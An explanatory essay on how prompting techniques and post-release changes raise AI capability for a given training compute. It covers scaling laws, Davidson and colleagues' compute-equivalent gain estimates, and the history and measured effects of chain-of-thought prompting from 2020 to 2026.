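# How prompting techniques and open model releases raised AI capability for a given amount of compute

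## How gains in capability for a given amount of compute are measured

How capable an AI model is depends partly on how much compute its developers used to train it, but also on how well they used it and on what people do with the model afterwards. Developers train a large model once, at great expense, and then they and others run it many times. Long after training ends, users and outside researchers keep finding ways to get better answers from the same model, and later developers match its performance with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, although larger training runs still help.

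Some of these improvements are well documented publicly. One is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Others include the changes outsiders made to the image generator Stable Diffusion and the language model LLaMA after their release, and the results of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Comparing such different improvements requires some vocabulary and a common unit.

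### What a model costs to train and to run

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers that are adjusted during training. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. During training, a program runs the model over a large body of text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

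Researchers count all this arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and call the total "compute". Developers use training compute once, to make the model. Each use of the model then takes run-time compute, which many sources call inference compute.

The usual estimate of training compute comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter for every token of training text:

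training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Running the finished model doesn't adjust its parameters, so each token takes only two operations per parameter, or about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took as much compute as running it on 900 billion tokens. A popular service can process more tokens than that, though no single user will come near it.

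The rule leaves out the computation that relates each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. For GPT-3 at its full length of 2,048 tokens, including this computation with the fuller formula from Kaplan and colleagues raises the estimate by less than 2%. The omission matters more for much longer texts.

Researchers measure capability by a model's loss or by its score on a benchmark. Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems.

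### Scaling laws and compute-optimal training

Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls smoothly, as a power law, as parameters, training text and compute grow, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their exponent for compute is about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%. These regularities, called scaling laws, are why it makes sense to express an improvement as an amount of compute.

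A fixed amount of compute can go toward a larger model or more training text, and the split that gives the lowest loss is called "compute-optimal". Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase into size. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that size and text should instead grow in equal proportion. They attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to a model shrink during training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which gave the short runs a higher loss than they could have reached.

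They then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad benchmark of exam questions, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

The rule of thumb from this work is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts GPT-3 and Gopher at only one or two. Under the rule, GPT-3's compute budget would have trained a model of roughly 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, other groups have also found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at roughly the same rate, though the best ratio of tokens to parameters varies with data quality.

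"Optimal" here refers only to training compute. A developer who expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model for longer than is optimal, because a smaller model uses less compute for each answer. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives the example of Llama 3 70B, which Meta reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount.

### Three different gains

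People describe at least three kinds of improvement as more capability "for the same compute", and the phrase holds something different fixed in each.

Training is more efficient when a model reaches the same score with less training compute. Researchers can measure this gain by comparing how much compute two models need to reach the same score, or what scores they reach with the same compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with Chinchilla and Gopher. Only newly trained models benefit from the gain.

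Better use of a finished model raises its score while leaving its parameters unchanged or nearly unchanged. For example, someone might reword the request, connect the model to a search engine, or have it attempt a problem fifty times. Training compute is fixed because the developers have already used it. Run-time compute often varies, and in many cases the gain comes from using more of it. Light fine-tuning (further training on a much smaller set of data) usually counts as better use too, because it takes very little compute compared with the original training.

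A model runs more efficiently when it produces the same output, or nearly the same, with fewer operations or less memory. Training compute may rise, since producing a faster version can take extra training. A model can also use less memory without performing fewer operations. For example, storing each parameter with fewer digits can let the model fit on a smaller machine.

A single change can bring more than one kind of gain. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same training compute, and because it is a quarter of the size, it also uses about a quarter of the compute per token to run. So a claim that a model is "four times more efficient" means little unless it specifies whether the saving is in training the model or running it.

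### The compute-equivalent gain

Few-shot prompting shows why a common unit is useful. To get a translation from English to French, a user can fill the prompt (the text given to the model) with several English sentences and their French versions, then add the sentence to translate. The model's parameters do not change. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. On CoQA, which tests question answering in conversation, it scored 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether a gain of about 7 points on TriviaQA is a larger advance than 3.5 points on CoQA.

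Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting such differences into training compute. Their compute-equivalent gain takes four steps:

1. Train a model compute-optimally with compute C, and record its score p without the technique.
2. Record the score p* of a model trained with the same C, this time with the technique.
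3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide. The gain is C′/C.

A gain of 5 thus means that the technique raised the score as much as five times the training compute would have.

GPT-3 makes a convenient example because Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of it, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all on 300 billion tokens. In the formula for training compute the tokens cancel, and the ratio of two budgets is simply the ratio of the two sizes. On SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, the version with 6.7 billion parameters and some examples in its prompt beat the 175-billion version with none. The smaller model took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP to train and the larger 3.15 × 10²³, so the gain is above 26. On PhysicalQA, which asks about everyday physical situations, the 6.7-billion version with examples beat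 only the 13-billion one, for a gain of about 2. (That comparison is also a little harsher, since the larger model's prompt contained one example instead of none.)

The gain from the same technique on the same model is therefore 26 or 2, depending on the test. The gain also depends on the model's size. Brown and colleagues found that examples often help larger models more, and that they barely helped the smallest versions.

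Davidson and colleagues estimate that few-shot prompting multiplies the compute needed to answer a question by 5 to 50, because the model has to process all the examples first. A model 26 times smaller uses 26 times less compute per token. If prompting multiplies compute by 5, the small model with examples still uses much less compute per question than the large model it replaces, but if the factor is 50, it uses nearly twice as much.

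### What the survey found

Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to fourteen techniques of five types: tool use, prompting, programs that organise the model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. They ran no experiments. For each technique, they searched a published paper for cases in which a smaller model with the technique outscored a larger one without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's gave a lower bound on the gain. Where no such pair existed, they sometimes fitted a curve to the scores of models without the technique and estimated the gain from it.

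Most of the techniques scored above 5, and many above 20. Epoch AI's summary under the same title gives a typical range of 5 to 30 on relevant benchmarks. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Most techniques did not change the compute needed to run the model, but a few raised it about a hundredfold. These figures omit human labour, which can be considerable. One method whose fine-tuning used about 0.001% of the original training compute relied on 800,000 human judgements of individual reasoning steps.

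The spread within a single technique is as informative as the headline. These are four of the survey's cases:

| Technique | Highest gain | Lowest gain | One-time cost, as share of training compute | Run-time cost, as multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | over 26 (SuperGLUE) | about 2 (PhysicalQA, CoQA) | none | 5 to 50 |
| Toolformer: fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 (facts, arithmetic, dates) | none (translation) | about 0.1% | 1 |
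| Retrieval: looking up similar passages in a database while predicting text | about 43 (one text-prediction dataset) | almost none (two others) | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
| InstructGPT: fine-tuning on human demonstrations and preferences | over 3,900 (human ratings) | none (many language benchmarks) | about 0.31% | 1 |

Toolformer got no significant benefit in translation, even though its tools included a translation system. InstructGPT's huge figure is based on human approval of its answers, which its training aimed to increase, and Davidson and colleagues themselves call the figure overly optimistic.

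### How far to trust the estimates

A gain of 20 on one benchmark does not make a model as useful overall as 20 times the training compute would. Extra training tends to improve performance on most kinds of task, while a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues state this caveat, but people often quote the number without it.

The "more than" signs are partly cautious, because published models come in a handful of sizes and a 6.7-billion-parameter model that beats the 175-billion one might have beaten a larger one too. But the figures are safe lower bounds only if the larger model was compute-optimal. GPT-3's largest version had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, which suggests that a better-proportioned model could have reached its score with less than 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. In that case, even "more than 26" may be too high. Davidson and colleagues make the same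 point about PaLM, the Google model family behind their figure of about 9 for chain of thought. On another family, which they expected to be less undertrained, they got between 1.2 and 2 on most datasets.

When they fitted curves, they could get much larger estimates than from direct comparisons. For fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text, directly comparing two models on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, gave a gain above 67, while the fitted curve gave 1,700. They considered some of the curve-based estimates implausibly high.

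Selection can also inflate these estimates. People who invent a technique choose the benchmarks on which to demonstrate it, and they have more reason to compare it with a larger model when the larger model does badly. On a benchmark where extra training barely helps, a modest improvement produces an enormous gain, because C′ has to be enormous before a plain model catches up. Davidson and colleagues then generally kept the highest ratio they found on each benchmark. This is sensible if the gain is the same at every model size, since the highest of several lower bounds is the tightest, but it selects the most favorable result if gains vary with size.

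The measure cannot be applied to some techniques. For example, an agent program that lets a model operate laboratory equipment or play Minecraft gives it abilities the model lacks on its own, so there is no C′ to estimate.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that their individual estimates are noisy but informative in aggregate. They seem right about the noise, but averaging doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction, and the selection of benchmarks and the undertraining of large models both inflate the estimates. Their finding that most techniques give gains above a factor of 5 is best read as applying to the tasks that suit each technique. Even so, the gains are strikingly large compared with the cost of the fine-tuning.

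The survey does not settle how gains combine. It suggests that returns probably diminish, so that two techniques worth 10 each would together yield less than 100. Yet its figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT is the product of 30 and 130, and a footnote to that figure multiplies 4 by 130 instead, giving 520.

A later write-up for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment, tried to extend the survey to estimate a trend over time. It produced very rough estimates, judged the existing data insufficient, and called for experiments, especially on how well different techniques combine.

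Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran controlled experiments on compute-equivalent gains, though for changes to how a model is built and trained. They altered one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much compute it then took to reach a fixed loss. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but they measured a 7.9-fold gain when they made the changes together.

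Gundlach and colleagues also found that some gains depend on scale. The Transformer, the design behind GPT-3, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When a gain varies with compute in this way, a single number describes it only at one level of compute. They did not test prompting, tools or fine-tuning, so their results are relevant to the survey's method but do not check its individual figures.

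## Chain-of-thought prompting, 2020 to 2022

Adding examples to a prompt raised GPT-3's scores on trivia and reading tests, but it did not make the model good at arithmetic. GPT-3 still got most two-digit multiplications wrong. Less than two months after OpenAI published the model, users found that when GPT-3 wrote out intermediate steps before its answer, it could solve arithmetic problems that it got wrong when it answered immediately.

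Researchers at Google named the technique chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022. It needs no further training, but the model generates more text for each answer.

### The players of AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model continues the story from whatever the player types. In the summer of 2020 the game offered a version called Dragon that ran on GPT-3. OpenAI was still giving few people direct access to GPT-3, so the game was one of the easier ways to experiment with it.

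In *NN Inner Monologue* (2021), Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who wrote about GPT-3 from early on, dates the discovery to July 2020 and credits players of the game and early users of OpenAI's programming interface. They noticed that the model usually failed at multiplication if they asked only for the result, but could get the right answer if they set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step.

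Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists the surviving evidence. Players on the message board 4chan put questions to Holo, a character from a Japanese novel series, and someone saved a screenshot of arithmetic from a scenario based on a visual novel character. The directory gives only the year for these. Two posts by a user named kleptid provide the most reliable date, 17 July 2020. Later that year, another user wrote that it helped to have GPT-3 add its own "internal monologue" in parentheses.

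The story reached a wide audience only in April 2026, when Alex Reisner, a staff writer at The Atlantic, published "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'". He also dates the invention to 2020 and argues that the AI industry is "just copying" the gamers' trick.

The dates support the gamers' claim to have been early. How well the trick worked is less clear, because people post the transcripts that impress them and nobody counted the failures. The charge of copying is harder to support. Gwern, who publicised the players' finding at the time, writes that academic groups later "rediscovered" it, which leaves open whether those groups had heard of it.

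### Scratchpads and other forerunners

The idea entered the research literature in February 2021 with *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, by Reynolds and McDonell. They pointed out that if a question forces a model to give its answer in the first word, the model has only one pass of computation to compute it. Some problems might be too hard for one pass but manageable in pieces, so they suggested opening the answer with a sentence such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They gave examples but did not test the idea on a benchmark of reasoning problems.

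In *Show Your Work*, published in November 2021, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues had language models write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before giving an answer. The tasks were addition, evaluating polynomials and predicting the output of short Python programs, where the model wrote down the program's state line by line. Models that used the scratchpad did better than models that predicted the result directly. Most of these experiments relied on fine-tuning, but prompting alone also improved results on polynomials.

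Earlier work had trained models to write out the steps to an answer in ordinary language. In 2017 Ling and co-authors trained a model from scratch to do this for algebra problems. In 2021 Cobbe and co-authors at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on written solutions to GSM8K, their benchmark of grade-school word problems. Training this way requires people to write thousands of good solutions, while prompting needs only a handful.

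### What the Google team tested

In *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a simple method by adding the reasoning steps to each example's answer in an ordinary few-shot prompt. They posted a first version of the paper on 28 January 2022 and published a longer one later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

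One of their illustrations, condensed, looks like this:

| Text | Ordinary prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have? | The same |
| Example answer | 11 | He had 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
| New question | A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many are left? | The same |
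| What the model writes | 27 | 23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

For the arithmetic tests, the team wrote eight such examples by hand, without tuning the wording, and used the same eight on every benchmark except one multiple-choice set. The baseline was standard few-shot prompting, where the examples had answers but no working. The team did no fine-tuning and took the most probable token at each step, so each question got a single attempt.

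The best-known result comes from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. It solved 18% of GSM8K problems with the ordinary prompt and 57% with the worked examples. The previous record was 55%, which Cobbe's team had set with a fine-tuned GPT-3 and a second model that checked its solutions. Without the checker, the fine-tuned GPT-3 had scored 33%.

This result is not in the January version. There, Wei and colleagues mainly used LaMDA, an earlier Google model with 137 billion parameters, and reported that its GSM8K score rose from 6.3% to 14.8%. The technique therefore looked much less impressive at first than it did a few months later with a bigger model.

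Some accounts give PaLM's score as 58.1% instead of 57%, most likely because they use the result with a calculator. Google's paper on PaLM reported 58% for chain-of-thought prompting when an external calculator did the arithmetic. Wei and colleagues had already tested a similar setup with LaMDA, using a Python program to evaluate each equation in the model's text and carry the corrected result into later equations. This raised LaMDA's GSM8K score from 14.8% to 19.5%, so the model had failed about 5% of the problems only because of arithmetic errors.

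The benefit depended heavily on the task. It was large on problems that needed several steps, but Wei and colleagues found that it was tiny or negative on a set of one-step word problems. With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM scored 75.6% on StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts, compared with a previous best of 69.4%. It scored 95.4% at judging whether sentences about sports were plausible, while an unaided sports enthusiast scored 84%. It gained almost nothing on CommonsenseQA, a standard test of everyday knowledge.

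They also built two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". In the other, it had to say whether a coin was still heads up after a series of people had flipped it or left it alone. With worked examples, PaLM solved nearly all the two-word names. It also managed many names of four words, although its examples had only two, while the ordinary prompt failed on these longer names. (On the coin task PaLM did not need help at the length its examples showed. LaMDA did.)

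### Why small models gained little

Chain-of-thought prompting did not help small models and often made their results worse. Wei and colleagues report that small models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought, and that the technique began to help only at around 100 billion parameters.

*NN Inner Monologue* gives a simple model that helps explain this. Suppose a problem takes n steps, the language model gets each step right with probability P, and one mistake ruins the answer. Its chance of success is P to the power n. For five steps, a model that is right 90% of the time per step succeeds on about 59% of problems, and one that is right 99% of the time succeeds on about 95%. A small improvement in each step therefore makes a large difference on long problems, and a weak model that writes more steps has more chances to go wrong. The calculation doesn't explain why writing a step down should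 make it more reliable.

Chain of thought can also help models below the threshold of 100 billion parameters. Davidson and colleagues used the same published results and found clear gains on some tasks in the PaLM models with 62 billion and even 8 billion parameters. The January version itself reports that a LaMDA model with 68 billion parameters improved considerably on letter joining. The size at which chain of thought starts to help seems to depend on the task and on how the developers trained the model.

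Wei and colleagues also gave the 540-billion-parameter PaLM problems that the 62-billion-parameter version had got wrong. The larger model solved many of those where the smaller one had skipped a step or misunderstood the question.

### Dots, equations and late explanations

A longer answer with reasoning in it differs from a short one in several ways, and any of them might be responsible for the gain. It contains the relevant equation, it gives the model more tokens to compute over, and it may bring useful knowledge to the fore. Wei and colleagues designed a prompt to isolate each of these. The January version gives LaMDA's scores on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step problems:

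| What the examples show | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 7.6% | 6.3% |
| Working, then answer | 45.0% | 14.8% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| A row of dots, then answer | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| Answer, then working | 7.6% | 5.9% |

None of the substitutes helped, except that an equation alone improved scores on problems of one or two steps, where the model can read it straight off the question. On harder problems, most of the difficulty is in finding the equation. When the examples gave the same working after the answer instead of before it, the model's answer could no longer depend on its own working, and the gain disappeared.

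The dots are the weakest of the three controls. There were as many dots as characters in the equation, which is usually fewer than a full chain of thought contains, and LaMDA had not been trained to use them. The result shows that extra tokens don't help automatically, but a model might be able to learn to use them.

The exact wording of the reasoning steps mattered much less. Two other team members wrote their own steps for the same eight questions, one person wrote a terser set, and three more prompts used random examples from GSM8K's training problems. Scores varied, but every version clearly beat the ordinary prompt.

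The team also read 100 of LaMDA's chains of thought. Of the 50 that ended in a correct answer, 48 were sound and two reached the right number by luck. Of the 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 23 were nearly right, with a slip such as a miscalculation or one missing step. The other 27 contained serious misunderstandings or were incoherent.

### The claim to be first

Several accounts say that the Google team toned down its claim to be first between versions of the paper, and a comparison of the texts supports this. The January version states that "our work is the first to use a prompting-based approach" to show that off-the-shelf language models of sufficient size can reason. The main text of the published version has no such sentence and does not explain why the claim was removed. It credits Ling and co-authors with pioneering the use of written rationales for word problems, and presents the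 new method as combining that idea with few-shot prompting.

The claim was already narrow in January, since it distinguished prompting from the earlier work with fine-tuning, but it was still too strong. Reynolds and McDonell had proposed step-by-step prompts eleven months before, and Nye and colleagues had tested a prompted scratchpad. Both versions cite Reynolds and McDonell in the main text, but only for the observation that results vary with the choice of prompt. Neither main text mentions AI Dungeon.

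The players had already found the effect, but the Google team made a real contribution by measuring it. In January 2022 the team became the first to show, across several models and more than a dozen tasks, how large the gain was, where it vanished, and which simpler explanations failed.

### "Let's think step by step"

In May 2022 Kojima, Gu and colleagues dropped the worked examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added one sentence after the question, "Let's think step by step", and let the model write. They then fed the question and the model's text back in with a second phrase to prompt the final answer, so that a program could extract it.

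"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" (2022) tested the effect of adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt that contained no worked examples. The model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Adding the phrase raised its score from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Prompts with eight worked examples scored higher, at 93.0% and 48.7%.

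The score depended heavily on which sentence was added. On MultiArith, it was 72.2% with Reynolds and McDonell's phrase about splitting the problem into steps, 57.5% with "Let's think", and 13.1% with "It's a beautiful day", which was lower than with no added sentence. As with worked examples, small models did not benefit, and on CommonsenseQA the added sentence lowered the score.

These results make it unlikely that the examples teach the model arithmetic, because a five-word sentence contains none. The model can already carry out the steps, and the prompt gets it to write them out.

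OpenAI's fine-tuning probably accounts for some of the improvement as well. In the January version of their paper, Wei and colleagues found that the original GPT-3 did about as well with worked examples as LaMDA, which scored 14.8% on GSM8K. The later model, which they presumed to be the same size, scored more than three times that with the same kind of prompt. But fine-tuning can't explain all of the improvement, because Kojima and colleagues saw gains of similar size with PaLM, which had no instruction fine-tuning.

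### How much training compute it replaces

Google trained all the PaLM models on 780 billion tokens, so, as with GPT-3, their training compute is proportional to their size. The 62-billion-parameter model took about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the 540-billion-parameter model took 8.7 times as much, about 2.5 × 10²⁴. Davidson and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting improved the smaller model's performance on GSM8K by more than scaling up to the larger model did, so they estimated a compute-equivalent gain of about 9.

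They got the same figure on MAWPS, a collection of mostly easier word problems, and on the sports questions. When the task was to join the last letters of two-word names, the prompt improved the 8-billion-parameter model more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter model did, so the gain was at least 540/8, or 67.5. The gain was above 9 when the names were longer than those in the examples. Gains were smaller on the other arithmetic and commonsense benchmarks.

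The figure of 67 is high mostly because increasing model size alone does little to improve letter joining. The figure of 9 is probably inflated because PaLM's largest version was undertrained, with only 1.4 training tokens per parameter, compared with nearly 13 for the 62-billion-parameter version.

Both numbers also apply only to particular model sizes, because the gain from chain of thought depends strongly on scale. On GSM8K, the gain for a sufficiently small model is below 1, because the prompt makes its answers worse. Direct comparison can't measure the gain for the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, whose score tripled, because Google had no larger PaLM to compare it with.

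### What it costs to run

Davidson and colleagues estimate that chain-of-thought prompting multiplies run-time compute by up to ten, because the example answers in the prompts are up to ten times as long when they include working. In the tennis-ball example, the full answer with working has 25 words, numbers and signs, about six times as many as the four in "The answer is 11".

Compare the small PaLM with working and the large one without. Compute per token is proportional to parameters, so for the tokens they write, the cost is

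62 × 10 = 620 for the small model, and 540 × 1 = 540 for the large one.

The small model uses about 15% more compute per answer than the large one. It uses less if its chains of thought are less than 8.7 times as long as the direct answer. By this estimate, chain-of-thought prompting cut training compute by nearly 90% and left compute per answer about the same.

Both models also have to process the question, so counting only the tokens they generate makes the small model look less efficient than it is. Suppose the question is 50 tokens, a direct answer is 5 and a worked answer is 50, and the service has already processed the examples and stored the result. The large model, answering directly, then handles 55 tokens, for 540 × 55 = 29,700 units of compute. The small model, writing a worked answer, handles 100 tokens, for 62 × 100 = 6,200 units, or about a fifth as much.

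A model can read all the tokens of a question at once, but it has to write its answer one token at a time. So a user who asks it to show its working will wait several times as long as for the answer alone.

### Why written steps help

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Many operations within a layer run in parallel, but the layers run in order, each using the results of the one below. If GPT-3 has to give its answer straight after the question, at most 96 layers of computation separate reading the last word from producing the result, whether the problem is 2 + 2 or one that takes twenty steps.

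Writing out intermediate steps gets around the limit. Each token the model produces becomes part of its input, so the computation for the next token starts again from the bottom layer with that new information available. With GPT-3's 96 layers, a worked answer of 25 tokens allows up to 25 × 96 = 2,400 layers in sequence. However, GPT-3 picks each token from about 50,000, so a token can carry at most 16 bits of what the model worked out in its top layer back to the bottom layer.

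This also explains the experiment with dots. Each dot adds parallel computation, but the token is known in advance to be a dot, so it carries no intermediate result back to the start of the network, unlike the written "5 + 6 = 11".

Theorists have turned this account into proofs. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal asked which problems a Transformer can solve as the input gets longer, depending on how many tokens it may write before answering:

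- With none, it can solve only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, this excludes some simple-looking tasks, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.
- If the number of written tokens grows with the logarithm of the input length, the range of problems widens only slightly.
- If it grows in proportion to the input length, the Transformer can solve any problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve by reading the input once.
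- If it grows as a polynomial of the input length, the Transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual definition of a tractable problem.

The two stronger results assume a slightly generalised version of the standard Transformer. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), Feng, Zhang and colleagues proved a result closer to the experiments. To evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations directly, a Transformer of fixed depth would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem, again assuming a standard conjecture. A model of constant size can solve the same problems if it writes out the derivation.

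These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training on ordinary text will find them. They also concern what happens as problems grow without limit. A GSM8K problem takes between two and eight steps, and the proofs don't show that 96 layers are too few for that. GPT-3's failures at short sums could equally come from what it learned. In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern speculates that because people rarely write out all their working, a model trained to imitate their text will tend to answer immediately unless the prompt leads it to do otherwise.

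The proofs also don't cover examples whose reasoning is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022), Boshi Wang, Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the examples with invalid steps, and the models kept 80 to 90% of the performance they had with correct examples. Performance depended more on whether the steps dealt with the quantities in the question and came in a sensible order. This fits the results from "Let's think step by step". One interpretation is that the examples mainly show the model what form its answer should take, so their logic need not be sound.

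The theory also does not establish that the written steps produce the answer. A model could use its extra tokens in a way the text does not reveal. Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought suggests how the model might have reached its answer, but they left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'". In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* still described the science as "far from settled".

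## What chain of thought adds now that models are trained to reason

In experiments in 2022, chain-of-thought prompting produced large gains on word problems and almost none on questions about everyday knowledge. Researchers still used it for nearly everything, including legal questions and essay scoring. Meanwhile, developers began training models to write out their steps unprompted, so the gain from the prompt now has to be measured separately from the gain from the written steps.

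### Where step-by-step prompts helped

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences for experiments that compared a chain-of-thought prompt with a request for a direct answer. They found 1,218 comparisons in 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompts raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking objects or sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it.

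They don't count that last 0.7-point gain as a success. A fair comparison would let the direct method use as much compute as the written steps do, for example by combining its answers to several prompts.

A few datasets outside mathematics and logic also showed large gains, but many of them contain hidden calculation. One navigation task requires the model to count steps. Each "moral scenarios" question in MMLU covers two situations, so the model has to combine two judgements into one answer.

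The team then ran its own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH. On commonsense questions and reading comprehension, direct answers did about as well. On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's response. (As a rule for deciding when to use the prompt, this has a flaw, since the user can't see the response in advance.)

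Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out why the steps help. A model first wrote a plan, which for a mathematics problem was a short Python program. The model then either answered directly from the plan or worked through it step by step. In a third setup, the researchers ran the program in a Python interpreter. The plan alone usually produced only a small part of the gain. Working through it helped much more, and in most cases running the program helped even more.

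In 2022, Wei's team thought LaMDA's main difficulty was finding the right equation. The newer models could write a workable plan, and their remaining difficulty was carrying it out. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) offers a related explanation. In its mathematical model, worked examples are most useful when every step applies the same rule, and they can lose their advantage when the steps differ.

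### Newer models need the prompt less

Sprague's team compared asking models to think step by step with asking them to answer immediately. Many users ask for neither and just type the question. In June 2025, Meincke, Mollick and co-authors at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania tested this case too, in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. They asked each of GPQA Diamond's 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions 25 times under each prompt.

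Asking models without special reasoning training to "think step by step" raised their scores by between about 4 points (GPT-4o-mini) and 13.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash) compared with asking for a direct answer. But many of these models wrote out steps even without being told to, and for them the instruction made little difference. In repeated trials, it also made answers more variable, so a model sometimes failed questions it otherwise got right.

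Models trained to reason gained less from chain-of-thought prompting. It raised the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini by about 3 points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by about 3, while responses took 20 to 80% longer. These results come from one small benchmark, so a 3-point difference is weak evidence of a real effect.

In August 2026, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues returned to GSM8K in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mathstral, which specialises in mathematics, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They tested each model with the problem alone and with several prompts, and averaged each result over ten runs with different random examples. The figures below for prompts with examples are the best across one to sixteen examples and all the formats they tried.

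| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| The problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Worked examples by people, from the benchmark | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Worked examples by the model itself, using "Let's think step by step" | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

In 2022 the added sentence roughly quadrupled a GPT-3 model's score on the same benchmark, but here it adds only 2.3 points for Mathstral and Qwen2.5. Llama 3.1 still gains 14 points, perhaps because it sometimes answers before working through the problem. In one transcript, it began a problem about mixing drinks with a wrong answer, reached the right number in its explanation, and then returned to the wrong one. Working written after the answer had not helped LaMDA either.

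Human-written examples made Mathstral much worse. Pushkin and colleagues attribute this to the distraction of imitating someone else's style and format while solving the problem. They claim that Qwen2.5 dropped similarly, to at most 83.4%, but their results include a score of 87.6%, only a point below its score when given the problem alone. So the evidence that examples do real harm comes mostly from Mathstral.

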